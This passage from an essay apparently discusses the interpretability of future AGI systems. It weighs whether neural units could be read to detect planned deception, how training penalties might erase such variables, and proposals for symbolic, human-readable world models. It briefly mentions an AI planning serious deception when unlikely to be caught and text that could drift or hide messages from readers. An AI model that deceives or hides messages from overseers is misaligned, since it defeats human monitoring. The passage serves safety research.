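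Even if it did work, we would still have to find out what each unit represents, and it might fail for some of the variables that matter most. According to the range theory, pure units are most efficient when the possible values of two variables, plotted together, nearly fill a rectangle. If a system never planned a serious deception when it was likely to get caught, the corner where both severity and risk are high would be empty, and under the theory, units could then mix the two variables. Designers could include the missing combinations in training. But Byrnes points out that they control only the AGI's "childhood environment", and that a system which keeps learning will eventually adapt to the real world, where they can't choose which combinations occur.

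The penalties might remove some variables altogether. A penalty on weights applies equally to a variable's connections however rarely the variable is useful, so it is most likely to remove variables that are rarely useful. If a variable affects only one plan in a million, its benefit to the system might be smaller than the penalty, even if it's the variable we most want to read.

Pure units also reduce flexibility, since a simple readout can perform far fewer tasks with them than with nonlinearly mixed units. This loss could be smaller for a machine, because engineers can add trainable layers that compute the combinations when needed. But those layers would themselves contain mixed units, so we might be able to read what the system believes in one layer and still not know how it combines those beliefs into a plan in the next.

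Another option is to have the system write its model in words, equations and code, as one reader of the essay proposed. The author doubted that this would stay readable. The wording might drift from ordinary usage or hide messages, and the text could grow to terabytes. Running a language model for every step of a query would also take far too much computing power.

*Research Agenda* (2025), a later proposal, aims to avoid reading a neural network at all. It accepts that neural networks may contain neat structures, but holds that we don't know how to interpret them. It instead proposes a process that compresses a large and varied body of data into a symbolic model, using a language such as Python to measure the model's complexity. An opaque network would be a poor choice under this measure because every parameter would add to the length of the description. Ideally, the result would be a world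 model without an agent attached, which people could study much as they study a large codebase.

One objection is that advanced world models are inevitably messy. The author replies that human world models are a counterexample, because people can reason explicitly about their own. They break complicated things into parts, such as a body into organs and cells, and understand each part separately. This argument is reasonable for concepts people can explain, but it doesn't cover the salesperson's rules of thumb, which work even though the salesperson can't state them. The author accepts that people may grasp some knowledge only by intuition, but expects that they could ultimately understand all of the new model.

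The plan also has a large gap. Before the process can learn an abstraction, something has to divide the raw data into sets of examples that share a structure, and the author has only preliminary ideas for automating this.
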